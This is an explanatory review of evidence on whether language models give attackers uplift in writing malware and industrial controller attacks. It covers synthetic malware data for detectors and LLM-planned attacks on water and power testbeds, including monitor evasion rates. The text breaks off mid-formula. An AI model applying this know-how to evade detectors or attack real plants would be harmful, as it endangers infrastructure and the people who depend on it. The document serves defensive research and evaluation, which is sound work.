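# Language models, malware and industrial control code: threat simulation and the evidence on uplift for attackers

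## Malware, industrial controllers and the meaning of uplift

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write malicious software and scripts that send commands to the industrial computers running pumps, valves and motors. Security teams use such code to train detectors and to rehearse realistic attacks in a controlled setting to test their defences, which they call threat simulation. Attackers may also find it useful. How worried anyone should be depends on whether a language model lets someone do harm that they could not do without it, or could do only more slowly. Researchers call that gain "uplift", and a good deal of the published work on AI and cyberattacks does not measure it.

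### Malware and how defenders find it

Malware is software written to damage a computer, disrupt it or get into it without permission. *Malware explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, lists types of malware including viruses, worms, trojans, ransomware and spyware. Static detection inspects a file without running it. The simplest scanners compare the file with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. Others reduce the file to a feature vector, a list of numbers for properties such as its size and the system functions it calls, and pass the list to a trained classifier. Behavioural detection watches a program run and reacts to suspicious actions, such as encrypting hundreds of documents in a minute.

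These methods fail in different situations. A malware variant is a piece of malware rewritten so that the file looks new but does the same job, and a signature for the old file may miss it. The variant still has to encrypt the documents, though, so behavioural detection can still catch it. Rewriting a program while keeping its function is a routine task for a language model, which is one reason variants come up so often in this research. But getting past a file scanner is only one step of an attack, and often not the hardest.

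### What a controller does

Industrial equipment is part of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The US standards institute NIST describes the basic unit of OT, the control loop, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures some physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator such as a valve or motor acts on the controller's command. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs one program over and over.

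A PLC might control a pump that fills a water tank, using a level sensor in the tank. Its program might start the pump when the level falls below 40% and stop it when the level rises above 80%. The PLC reads the sensor, works through these rules, sends the pump its command and begins again. The water level changes slightly during each pass, so the next reading differs from the last. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real controllers, calls each pass an input-compute-output scan.

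The rules about 40% and 80% are the control logic, the program that runs inside the PLC. Engineers often write it as ladder diagrams, which look like drawings of electrical relays, or in structured text, which looks more like ordinary programming. They load it onto the PLC from an engineering workstation. A client script, by contrast, runs on an ordinary computer, connects to the PLC over an industrial protocol, and reads or changes values stored in the PLC. News reports tend not to distinguish between the two, so "AI writes code to attack a PLC" could mean either.

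Sending commands from a client script and replacing the control logic would affect the tank differently. Suppose an intruder's client script switches the pump on when the level is at 85%. The PLC accepts the command, but on its next scan the control logic reads 85%, applies the second rule and switches the pump off, so nothing overflows. An intruder who had replaced the control logic would have removed that rule. Zhou and colleagues treat an accepted write as an intermediate result because the value may have no bearing on the process, the control logic may overwrite it, or the process may change too briefly to matter. Client scripts can still do harm. NIST lists unauthorised commands and altered alarm thresholds among the incidents that can damage equipment or endanger life.

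Most attack studies test client scripts, which communicate with a controller from outside. In *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026) audited model-written Python attack scripts of this kind, all meant to use an industrial protocol, and distinguished this from research on whether models write correct control logic for legitimate use. Zhou and colleagues let their agents read and write values on a running controller but barred them from managing the controller itself. Good results in such tests are evidence that a model can send commands, but much weaker evidence that it could write sabotaged control logic that keeps a plant looking normal while it malfunctions.

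### Why these attacks have been hard

Rashid and colleagues write that PLC attacks have historically required knowledge of the process, familiarity with the vendor's protocol and time with real hardware. The two best-known cases support this.

Stuxnet, a worm that the security company Symantec analysed in 2010 and 2011, attacked control logic in the strict sense. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), it was ultimately meant to change the code on PLCs so that the machinery did what the attacker wanted, and to hide the changes from the operators. It was also designed for a very specific target. The trade report *Stuxnet targets Vacon inverters* relays Symantec's finding that the worm needed a specific Siemens processor and communications module, motor drives from at least one of two vendors, and drives running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, a range that few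 applications use.

Symantec's analysts had the Stuxnet worm's code and knew that it modified programmable logic controllers (PLCs), but they could not tell what it was for until an expert in Profibus, an industrial network standard, gave them a tip. O Murchu (2010) explains in the slide talk *Stuxnet* that it is hard to tell what PLC code does in the real world without knowing what equipment is connected to the controller's inputs and outputs. If professionals could not work out from the code what kind of plant it targeted, whoever wrote it must already have known the plant.

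Triton, which came to light in August 2017 at an industrial site in the Middle East, shows how much work the protocol and the hardware demand of attackers. MITRE's *Triton* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes a framework for interacting with Triconex safety controllers, which shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. The controllers use a proprietary protocol, and SecurityWeek reported that the developers reverse-engineered a legitimate file to learn how the devices worked. Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack* adds that the evidence for this came from the malware's own Python scripts. Even so, the intruders caused two safety controllers to enter a failed safe mode, apparently by accident, which stopped the plant. Defenders who wanted to study the attack had to do similar work. In *TRITON*, Carcano (2018) recounts buying the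 components, improvising when the team could not find a set of cables, and then reverse-engineering the vendor's software.

Rashid and colleagues hold that language models now supply part of this combination. The protocol looks like the easiest part for a model to supply, since a model trained on manuals and public code libraries can reproduce much of what they contain. But a model cannot identify which drives a given plant has, or what a given output is wired to, unless someone finds out and supplies that information or the model can probe the equipment itself. A US government warning in 2026 about Siemens controllers shows that the question of how much a model could replace is still current.

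### Four different things called "generated"

*Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) defines a generative model as one that learns the distribution of some data from a sample and then produces new instances of that data. The definition applies to any kind of data. In security research, "generated" covers at least four kinds of output, which differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

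Some studies generate feature vectors, usually to enlarge the training set of a malware classifier. A synthetic vector may list a program's size and the functions it calls, but those numbers are usually not enough to produce a working program.

Others generate descriptions of attacks, or traces of sensor readings, such as a tank level that rises while the pump is recorded as off. These are useful for testing anomaly detectors, which learn what normal readings or network traffic look like and raise an alarm when new data differ. An attack description might give an attack planner ideas, but somebody would still have to turn it into something that works.

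Source code takes less work to put to use. Anyone with the right tools can run it, and if it fails they can ask the model to fix it. An agent's actions take even less work. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out on a live system and returns the result, and the model then picks the next action. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiments had a command line, Python and public protocol libraries, and no person translated anything between the model and the controller.

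So only source code and agents' actions can directly serve an attacker. A paper that reports "realistic synthetic malware" may have produced only vectors, in which case its accuracy figures are evidence about detectors and hardly any evidence about what attackers gain.

### Defining uplift

The plainest definition of uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with baseline tools)

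Both terms refer to the same attacker, or to comparable ones, attempting the same task in the same time. The baseline is what that attacker could achieve without the AI system, using a search engine, documentation and public hacking tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) insist on this baseline in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. A comparison group without web access performs worse than real attackers would, which makes the AI look more helpful than it is.

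In an invented example, 10 of 100 novices succeed at an attack exercise with ordinary tools, and 25 of 100 similar novices succeed when they also have a language model. The uplift is 15 percentage points as a difference, or 2.5 as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks measured in different units. But the ratio can vary widely even when the difference stays the same, as three more invented cases show.

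| Success with baseline tools | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 |
| 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1.25 |
| 0% | 15% | 15 points | undefined |

Vaccaro and colleagues treat the last row as infinite uplift, a sign that the model has given people a wholly new capability, and think this deserves the highest scrutiny. That seems right if the baseline is zero, but in a small trial it may only appear to be zero: if none of 20 people succeed, the true rate could still be above 10%, and a single success in the AI group would make the ratio infinite. The ratio also has a ceiling. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials around the smallest effect of safety concern and give a factor of 5 as an example, but a task on which more than 20% succeed unaided cannot reach that factor, because success cannot exceed 100%. Reporting both figures next to the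 baseline is safer.

An attacker using AI might succeed just as often but faster, so researchers also compare the hours to completion. These comparisons can mislead because people who fail have no finishing time. If the AI helps a number of slow novices finish when they would otherwise have failed, the average time among those who finish can go up even though everyone worked faster than they would have alone. The expected cost of a success depends partly on how likely each attempt is to work. If an attempt costs $1,000 (another invented figure) and the AI itself costs almost nothing, raising the success rate from 10% to 25% cuts the expected spending per success from $10,000 to $4,000.

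AI may also increase the number of people capable of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) treats this separately from the chance of success. It defines "efficacy uplift" as the ratio of the success probability with AI to the probability without it, and "volume uplift" as the same ratio for the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes. The product of the two is the overall increase in successful attacks. If 1,000 people each make one attempt a year and 10% succeed, there are 100 successful attacks; if AI draws in another 500 people and raises the success rate to 25%, there are 375. A trial with a fixed set of participants would detect the 2.5-fold rise in the success rate but not the 1.5-fold rise in the number of attackers.

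Uplift also depends on who is using the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a study of biological risks, argues that state actors may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high baseline, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff and equipment. It recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each group of users. The same reasoning applies to industrial targets. Murray and colleagues excluded hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure from their scenarios as unrealistic because hobbyists are generally unable to carry them out. That places hobbyists near the bottom row of the table, where ratios are least reliable.

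Not everyone uses "uplift" in this sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting definitions. A RAND paper counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) links the term to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used it for the change in performance between model versions, which doesn't involve human performance. Developers' safety policies also use the term vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that sets its threshold at "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, and notes that the policy never defines "material".

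### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

Suppose a model, working alone, solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises. This score does not show that the model gives attackers a large uplift, or any at all. Of the invented novices, 10% succeed without AI and 25% with it, and neither figure can be calculated from the 60%. The novices might already solve 60% of the exercises with a search engine, in which case the model may add nothing. They might be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones and do far worse with it than it does alone. An expert with the same model might do far better than 60%.

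Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for three groups in every study: people with ordinary tools, the AI by itself, and people with the AI. A benchmark tests only the AI by itself. It comes closest to being informative for autonomous agents, because the human contributes little beyond the goal and the agent's own success rate can stand in for P(success with AI) on those exact tasks. But it still lacks the baseline, which is how often people succeed with ordinary tools.

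To get from a score to uplift, researchers can either run the comparison on people, as RAND did in a randomised trial, or ask experts what the score implies. Murray and colleagues, who called capability tests an "imperfect proxy" for risk, took the second approach. They asked nine cybersecurity specialists how each part of a ransomware scenario would change if attackers had an AI able to solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. The specialists agreed fairly closely on probabilities but much less on quantities, such as the number of attackers, and their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder.

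## Synthetic malware data for training detectors

Feature vectors are the generated output furthest from a working attack, and the people who generate them are mostly defenders. Classifiers need examples, but most malware families (groups of variants that do the same job) supply very few. BODMAS, a public collection of Windows malware from 2019 and 2020, holds 57,293 samples from 582 families. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) found 57 families with at least 100 samples. The other 525 have about 5,300 samples between them, an average of roughly ten each.

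A classifier trained on such a collection can score well overall while misclassifying rare families, which include every new family at first. In *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI*, Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 35 papers on security classifiers. Limited or biased training data had hurt the results in 20 of them, and concept drift had hurt the results in 14. Concept drift is the growing mismatch between the malware a classifier was trained on and later malware. Attackers cause some of this drift on purpose. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them.

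When malware changes, the usual remedy is to have experts label new samples and then retrain the detector. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and Potika, 2026) found that retraining only when drift appears gives about the same accuracy as constant retraining, with less work. Both approaches still require someone to collect the new malware first. Data augmentation, which adds artificial examples to the training set, is an attempt to prepare the detector before that happens.

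### From a program to 104 numbers

For *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI* (2025), Bao, Trousil and colleagues disassembled about 40,000 malware files from 25 families into processor instructions. They kept only the opcodes, the names of the operations, such as "mov" (copy a value) or "call" (run a function), and dropped the registers and addresses, which specify what each operation acts on.

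Next they applied Word2Vec, a language-processing technique that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. Here the words were opcodes, and each opcode received 104 numbers. To get one vector v for a whole file with n opcodes, they averaged the opcode vectors w:

v = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Whether a file has three opcodes or 2,044, it is averaged into a list of 104 numbers. Three generators trained on these lists each output new lists of 104 numbers.

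### Three generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a synthetic vector. The discriminator D receives a vector and estimates the probability that it is real. In the standard form, training D raises the following quantity and training G lowers it:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real vector and E means the average over many samples. Bauer and Bindschaedler note that training fails unless the two networks improve at a similar pace. Even when they do, the generator may produce only a few high-scoring outputs instead of covering the variety in the data, a fault known as mode collapse. This is serious because the generator is meant to add variety.

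The Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) replaces the discriminator with a critic C, which gives each vector an unbounded score instead of a probability. Training the critic minimises this loss:

L = E[C(G(z))] − E[C(x)] + λ · E[(‖∇C(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

The first two terms are the average score of synthetic vectors minus the average score of real ones, so the loss falls as the critic scores real vectors higher. In the last term, x̂ is a random point on the line between a real vector and a synthetic one, ∇C(x̂) is the gradient of the score at that point, ‖ ‖ is its length, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the slope of the score close to 1. The gap between the two averages then approximates a distance between the real and synthetic data, which gives the generator a usable direction for improvement even when the critic easily tells the two apart.

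Diffusion models have no opposing network. Training takes a real vector x₀ and adds random noise ε in steps, so that after t steps

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. A network ε_θ receives the noisy vector and the step number and learns to predict the noise, by minimising

E[‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²]

To generate a vector, the model runs the process backwards, removing a little predicted noise at each step until a clean vector remains. The standard recipe worked poorly on opcode vectors, so Bao and colleagues stopped adding noise halfway and started generation from noised copies of real vectors instead of pure noise. They report that this starting point was 96% noise, compared with 99% in the standard method. The remaining trace of a real vector presumably helps each synthetic one resemble the originals.

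### What the headline percentages measure

The abstract reports an overall classification performance of 96%, an improvement of 8%, and gains of up to 60% on average for minor classes. The measure behind the first two figures is the F1 score, which combines precision (of the files assigned to a family, the share that belong there) with recall (of the family's files, the share that the classifier finds):

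F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Bao and colleagues ran six tests on the synthetic vectors. Four of the tests produce one overall number for each generator. The classifier in the table is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Test | Diffusion | WGAN-GP | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on synthetic, test on real (F1) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Train on real, test on synthetic (F1) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
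| Average gap from real data in median cosine similarity | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.176 |
| Train on real plus synthetic, test on real (F1; 0.87 without synthetic data) | 0.951 | 0.945 | 0.942 |

The fifth test was a two-dimensional plot of one family whose real samples form a ring of separate clusters. The diffusion samples followed the ring, while both kinds of GAN produced a clump in the middle. In the last test, classifiers tried to tell real vectors from synthetic ones, and an F1 of 0.5 would have meant they could not. On held-out data, the classifiers scored between 0.79 and 0.99 against diffusion vectors for the four families with published scores. So the diffusion vectors lie near the real ones but are still fairly easy to distinguish from them.

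The 8% improvement is a gain of eight percentage points in F1, from 0.87 to 0.951, in the bottom row of the results table. The final score is 95% in both that table and the conclusion, and 96% appears only in the abstract. The 60% figure also appears only in the abstract, which doesn't list the malware families it covers.

Also, only the random forest's score rose. Two other standard classifiers, a support vector machine and a small neural network, scored a perfect 1.0 on the real data before the targeted augmentation that produced the bottom row. Anyone working with these vectors could have used either of those classifiers without the synthetic data.

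Perfect scores across 25 malware families are suspicious, and the probable cause is that Bao and colleagues trained a separate Word2Vec model for each family. Only the positions of Word2Vec vectors relative to one another carry meaning, so "mov" can have different coordinates in different families' models. A file's averaged vector may therefore reveal which model produced it, and so which family the file came from. An analyst with an unknown file would have to know its family before choosing the model to compute its vector. If this is what happened, the scores are not evidence of how well the method would perform on unlabelled files.

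The plain GAN did worst on every measure of realism, yet in the bottom row, adding its vectors raised the score almost as much as adding the diffusion model's. Perhaps the random forest mainly needed more examples of certain families, and their quality hardly mattered. Adding duplicates of real samples instead would have tested this, but the study doesn't include that comparison. The team also chose which families to supplement by trying F1 thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99 and keeping the one with the best result. They describe no separate validation data for that choice, so part of the gain may come from the tuning.

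### Families with two distinct samples

The 25 families are much more unequal in size once duplicates are removed. Counting duplicates, the smallest has 839 samples and the largest 4,355. Removing them leaves about 24,300 of the 39,600 samples. Lamechi.B drops from 971 samples to 2, Diplugem from 2,269 to 3, and Systex.A from 1,098 to 4.

Bao and colleagues kept duplicates in the training set to make it larger but removed them for testing. Removing them was right, since otherwise one easy sample could count hundreds of times. But it left at most two Lamechi.B files in the test set, so a single file can move the family's recall by 50 points or more. Even a perfect result would show little, because a classifier that is right only 47% of the time will get two out of two in 22% of attempts and four out of four in about 5%.

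The paper also doesn't report keeping every copy of a test sample out of training. If copies stayed in, the classifier had already seen those test items with their labels. If all copies were removed, the generator had at most one distinct Lamechi.B sample to learn from, which is too few to learn how the family varies.

The effect of these families on the overall score depends on the averaging method, which the study doesn't specify. If every family counts equally, each has a weight of 0.04, so two families going from 0 to 1 would add 0.08, nearly all of the reported improvement. If families are weighted by size, nine samples among 24,300 make no visible difference, and the gain must come from elsewhere. The 60% for minor classes is harder to defend under either method, because an average over small classes could depend on a few files. Kanchi and colleagues excluded malware classes with 20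 or fewer test samples, which would have removed all three of these families.

### Tests on malware that appeared later

A defender needs a classifier that can handle future malware, and the 25-family dataset represents it poorly. Bao and colleagues took 22 of the families from one of their two sources and chose the largest available, so none of the 22 resembles a campaign in its first week. They also say that their generators cannot produce attacks with fundamentally different characteristics from those in the training data.

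Kanchi and colleagues ran a harder test, training a family classifier on the first month of BODMAS and testing it on each of the next 12 months. They concentrated on the five families where performance fell most. Their own generator, Nimai, is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress samples into short codes and to decode new codes into new samples. Its synthetic vectors improved the classifier in eight of the 12 months, and no method helped in the other four. The largest gain came in month 5, when drift was severe and the F1 score, averaged equally over families, rose from 36% to 58%. They report this as a 59% gain because they divide the 22-point rise by the starting score. By that measure, the average gains outside the two worst months ranged from about 4% to 22%.

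The ranking of generators differed from the one in the opcode study. A diffusion model gave reliable gains in four months, a GAN in two, and SMOTE, an older method that interpolates between neighbouring real samples, in one. Two generators built on small language models failed to produce any BODMAS data. One of them could accept only 1,024 tokens (chunks of text), but each sample needed more than 21,000. Current language models accept far longer inputs, so this failure is weak evidence about what they could do.

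Kanchi and colleagues also tried to repair a classifier after drift had set in, by labelling at most 64 new samples and generating synthetic vectors around them. In month 6 this gave an F1 of 54%, against 33% for retraining on the same labelled samples alone. This comparison is more persuasive than most results in this area because it isolates the effect of the synthetic data. But 54% is still a poor score, and it was the best obtained from several possible months of new samples. The repair did not help in the ten months with milder drift.

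Rullo imitated the start of a campaign more directly. For each of the 57 larger BODMAS families in turn, a detector called MalConv trained on all the other families plus only five samples of the target family, and then faced that family's ten most recent samples. MalConv caught all ten in 34 families, presumably because new malware often resembles older malware. For the remaining 23, Rullo generated 50 synthetic vectors per family using

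m = g + α · Δ

where g is the vector of a harmless program, Δ is the direction in which the target family differs from harmless programs, and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. The resulting vectors represent malware that looks a lot like legitimate software.

After retraining on the synthetic vectors, the detector caught 558 of the 570 recent samples, up from 510. It had already caught all 340 samples from 34 of the families, so the improvement was in the other 230, where detections rose from 170 to 218. But false alarms on harmless files rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. On a network with 100,000 harmless files, a rate of 8% means 8,000 false alarms. Any detector catches more malware if it is set to flag more files, and Rullo does not compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate, so this may explain some of the improvement. Using the direction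 of an unrelated family made detection worse in 14 of 23 cases, so the synthetic vectors probably do carry some information about their family, though in the other nine cases the unrelated family's direction worked at least as well.

Some researchers create synthetic data without a generator. *CITADEL* (2025) describes flipping random bits in the feature vectors of Android malware to imitate changes such as a switch from stealing data by text message to stealing it over encrypted web traffic. Random flips aren't based on a prediction of which features an attacker will change, but they may keep a classifier from relying too heavily on a few features.

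### Why the vectors are no use to an attacker

Averaging destroys the order of the opcodes. The sequences "mov, sub, call" and "call, mov, sub" have the same average, and so does either one repeated a hundred times. The registers and addresses are also gone, so nobody could recover a working program from the vector of a real file. A synthetic vector may not even be the average of any possible program, which is why Rullo calls such vectors "phantoms". Turning feature vectors back into runnable code is a separate and much harder problem. Bao and colleagues also needed real malware as their input, so anyone able to repeat their work already has something more dangerous than the output.

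One of Rullo's comparisons bears on the baseline for attackers. It used 11 existing techniques from a public research toolkit, none involving a language model, to alter real malware files until MalConv classified them as harmless. The most successful technique succeeded on 96.5% of the files. Rullo did not run the altered files to check that they still worked, and a research detector is probably easier to evade than a commercial product with several layers of defence. Still, if a language model rewrites malware to evade a file classifier, the uplift is only what it achieves beyond tools like these.

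## Generated attacks for testing industrial anomaly detectors

Most industrial plants have no recorded attacks of their own. An anomaly detector can learn normal behaviour without them, but its developers need attacks to find out what it misses. Some researchers now ask language models to invent these attacks. The results range from one-line descriptions to altered messages on a network of real controllers, and the one-line descriptions are much weaker evidence of what a model can do.

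### The shortage of recorded attacks

Attacking a working plant is dangerous, so researchers build testbeds. A widely used one is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) in Singapore, a small six-stage plant that produces about five gallons of treated water a minute. Its public dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which experts carried out 36 attacks they had designed. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the work was slow because the designers had to understand how the stages interact, and that some of their attacks had no effect. Other testbeds are too risky to attack; *AttackLLM* (Ahmed, 2025) mentions a smart-grid testbed on which researchers could not collect any attack data for safety reasons.

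Most of the public datasets also concentrate on the same stage of an attack. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) found 83 datasets through earlier surveys, and about 71 of them focus on the last stage, when the intruder disrupts the process. Only about seven follow an intruder from the office network into the plant, and about 13 contain data from real operations. *Mind the Gap* (2025) checked datasets against 94 techniques relevant to the energy sector and found that SWaT fully covers 11. Reprogramming a PLC, as Stuxnet did, had minimal coverage.

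Having few attack types is a problem because detectors may recognise only the attacks they were trained on. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, tested this with three machine-learning detectors and a gas-pipeline dataset containing seven categories of attack. They removed one category at a time from the training data and measured how much of that category each detector still caught. A random forest caught 97.8% of malicious parameter commands when trained on them, but 2.2% when not. It did better on some other categories and still caught every malicious function code. All three detectors learned from labelled attacks, so the drop doesn't carry over directly to detectors that learn only normal behaviour. But Kus and colleagues note that those generally detect fewer attacks and raise more false alarms.

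Resampling cannot fill the gap. SMOTE, the interpolation method from the malware studies, turns two similar recorded attack samples x_i and x_j into a new one:

x_new = x_i + u · (x_j − x_i), with u a random number between 0 and 1

SMOTE varies known anomalies without adding new scenarios, as Umer and colleagues point out. Given two recordings of a tank overflow, one with the level rising 10 mm a minute and one with 20 mm, it can produce an overflow at 15 mm a minute but not a chemical overdose. It can also produce nonsensical valve readings. SWaT records a valve as 0 when it is moving, 1 when closed and 2 when open, so the midpoint between "moving" and "open" is "closed". Versions of SMOTE for categorical data avoid that error, but they too only recombine what the dataset already contains.

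### Attack patterns from a language model

AttackLLM starts from control invariants, rules that hold while the plant runs normally. In SWaT's first stage, for example, the inlet valve opens when the tank level falls below 500 mm and closes when it rises above 800 mm. One language-model agent infers these rules from recorded sensor readings, another extracts them from design documents, and a third checks the proposed rules against the recordings. The first two agents then write attacks that would violate the rules. Ahmed used Microsoft Copilot, based on GPT-4, and DeepSeek-V3, both well behind current models.

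In the first stage, four of seven rules passed the check. The other three described what happens at extreme water levels and failed because the recordings contained no examples of such levels. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *GridStratLLM*, criticise this step because it can reject rules that an agent has correctly worked out from the documents. This is a problem for a system that generates attacks, because the rules most likely to fail are those about emergencies.

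Each finished attack pattern is a row of text that names a target, a manipulated value and the expected effect. One row pairs a false low reading from the tank with an overflow. Another consists of "physical tampering" and the effect "unpredictable system behavior". A detector cannot process these rows because its input is a second-by-second record of every sensor during the attack. Somebody would have to run or simulate the attack to get that record.

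AttackLLM produced 159 attacks for the whole plant, of which Ahmed counts 120 as validated, compared with 36 from the experts. In the first stage, it reproduced nine of the ten expert attacks and added 20 others. Ahmed concludes that the generated patterns surpass the experts' in quality and quantity. The counts support the claim about quantity. To assess quality, he compared the inferred rules with the design documents, the attacks with the experts' list, and one model's output with the other's.

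These comparisons can't show that a new attack works, because design documents describe normal operation, a new attack won't be on the experts' list, and two models can make the same mistake. The nine matches are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the expert attacks had been public since 2017 and either model may have been trained on them. Ahmed ran none of the patterns on the plant or against a detector, so his statement that some of them evade conventional detection is a prediction.

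Testing the patterns would have revealed at least one error. In one of Copilot's patterns, the attacker slowly raises the reported tank level above the upper threshold so that the pump keeps running and drains the tank. The example given for this high level is 140, but SWaT's low-level limit is 250 mm. The controller would therefore treat the tank as nearly empty and stop the pump, and the tank would not drain.

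### Mined patterns and a test on the plant

Umer and colleagues, a team that includes Ahmed, generated far more patterns without a language model, and they did try some of them on SWaT. Their method, association rule mining, looks for values that tend to occur together. They reduced 15 devices to two states each, such as open or closed, and searched the recordings of the 36 expert attacks for rules of the form X ⟹ Y ("when X holds, so does Y"). Two quantities decide which rules to keep:

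support(X) = share of all recorded rows in which X holds

confidence(X ⟹ Y) = support(X and Y) / support(X)

The search produced 835,020 rules. Most described normal operation, because an attack disturbs only a few devices. The team mined seven days of normal data the same way and deleted every attack rule that also appeared there, which left 117,960.

The rules are much less varied than that number suggests. Fifteen two-state devices have only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 complete combinations of settings. There are more rules than combinations because a rule can cover only some of the devices, and because one combination yields several rules depending on which setting comes after the arrow. Two of the rules the team tested contain the same six settings in a different order, and both made the water level in the raw water tank rise towards overflow.

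The test on the plant used 24 randomly chosen rules, and each run lasted two to seven minutes. Nineteen rules had an effect, two had none, and in three cases the plant was already operating as the rule prescribed. For eight of the 24, the team first had to put other valves or pumps into a particular state, often because the plant's interlocks (built-in safety conditions) would otherwise have blocked the attack. With a sample this small, the true share of rules that have an effect could be from about 60% to 90%. Many of the effects were repeated, as 14 of the 19 successful rules overfilled the raw water tank, stopped a later tank from filling or upset the water chemistry.

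The mined patterns are therefore much better supported than AttackLLM's, but mining them requires recordings of earlier attacks on the same plant, which hardly any operator has. AttackLLM needs only design documents and a record of ordinary operation. Its untested proposals could also go through the kind of check that Umer and colleagues used. *RISK* (2026) describes a system in which a language model only suggests candidate attacks. Other software then compares them with the limits of the process and runs them on a virtual PLC to see whether the plant could still recover once operators noticed the attack. A test on a virtual controller is less convincing than one on a real plant, but it would have caught the 140 mm mistake.

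### Coordinated attacks on a small power network

GridStratLLM, built at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, carries out its attacks on a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, in which real controllers run a simulated solar plant, wind plant and battery under a commercial control system. For each attack, the software picks one of five unsafe states at random and prompts a language model for a plan to cause it. The model can look up recent sensor values and its own earlier plans, up to 25 times in total, before it submits a timetable of which signals to change and by how much. A validator checks that the plan is executable, and 53.8% of plans passed at the first attempt. Up to five attack programs on separate network connections then carry out the plan by altering values in transit between the control centre and the plants.

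Kellerer and Hagenmeyer used four language models that were among the newest in early 2026. The resulting dataset contains 436 attacks and runs for 24 hours and 11 minutes, including 1 hour and 45 minutes recorded without attacks. In 212 of the attacks, the plan was coordinated, meaning it used more than one attack program. The models used three programs in only one plan.

Two network monitors watched the traffic: Zeek, which is open source, and a commercial product.

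| Planning model | Attacks (coordinated) | Attacker connections | Detected by commercial monitor | Detected by Zeek | Attacks with a visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 149 (26) | 15 | 40.0% | 26.6% | 38.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 118 (88) | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1 March | 69 (62) | 23 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3 March | 46 (23) | 23 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 84.8% |
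| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 (13) | 17 | 35.2% | 35.2% | 25.9% |

Over the five recordings, the commercial monitor detected an average of 33.1% of attacker connections and Zeek about 30.4%, although Kellerer and Hagenmeyer give 33.1% for both. These are percentages of connections, and the 436 attacks ran over 105 connections. A missed connection may have carried many attacks or very few, so readers can't work out from the table what share of attacks went unnoticed. A connection counted as detected if the monitor raised any event about it, whether or not an operator would have recognised an attack.

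These monitors look for new devices, connections and protocols, and do not check whether a reported battery charge is plausible. Missing two-thirds of the connections is a poor result for such a tool, but it is little evidence about anomaly detectors that learn how the physical process behaves.

For the last column, which Kellerer and Hagenmeyer call "impact achieved", another language model, Mistral Small 4, compared sensor values from before, during and after each attack and judged whether any signal showed signs of modification. The column doesn't measure damage or whether the plant reached the unsafe state, and an attack too subtle for Mistral to detect would count as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 84.8% may therefore mean that its attacks were more effective, or only that its changes were larger and easier to spot.

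The experiment did not test the abstract's warning that language models enable "even attackers lacking expert knowledge" to coordinate large attacks. The attacker already had access to the network, and the researchers supplied a description of the network and a list of the signals, which they call expert knowledge. They also did not compare the models with a human planner or a script that picks signals at random, so the results do not measure uplift.

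ICSSPulse (Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues, 2026) lets students and testers scan simulated industrial devices and read or change their values through a web page. It uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, only to write the final report. The platform leaves out physical disruption, controller reprogramming and multi-stage attacks. It may be useful for training people, but it is not evidence that a model can plan an attack.

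### What makes a simulated attack useful

A simulated attack has to be physically possible. The level h of a tank with base area A changes according to the inflow and outflow:

h(t + Δt) = h(t) + (q_in − q_out) · Δt / A

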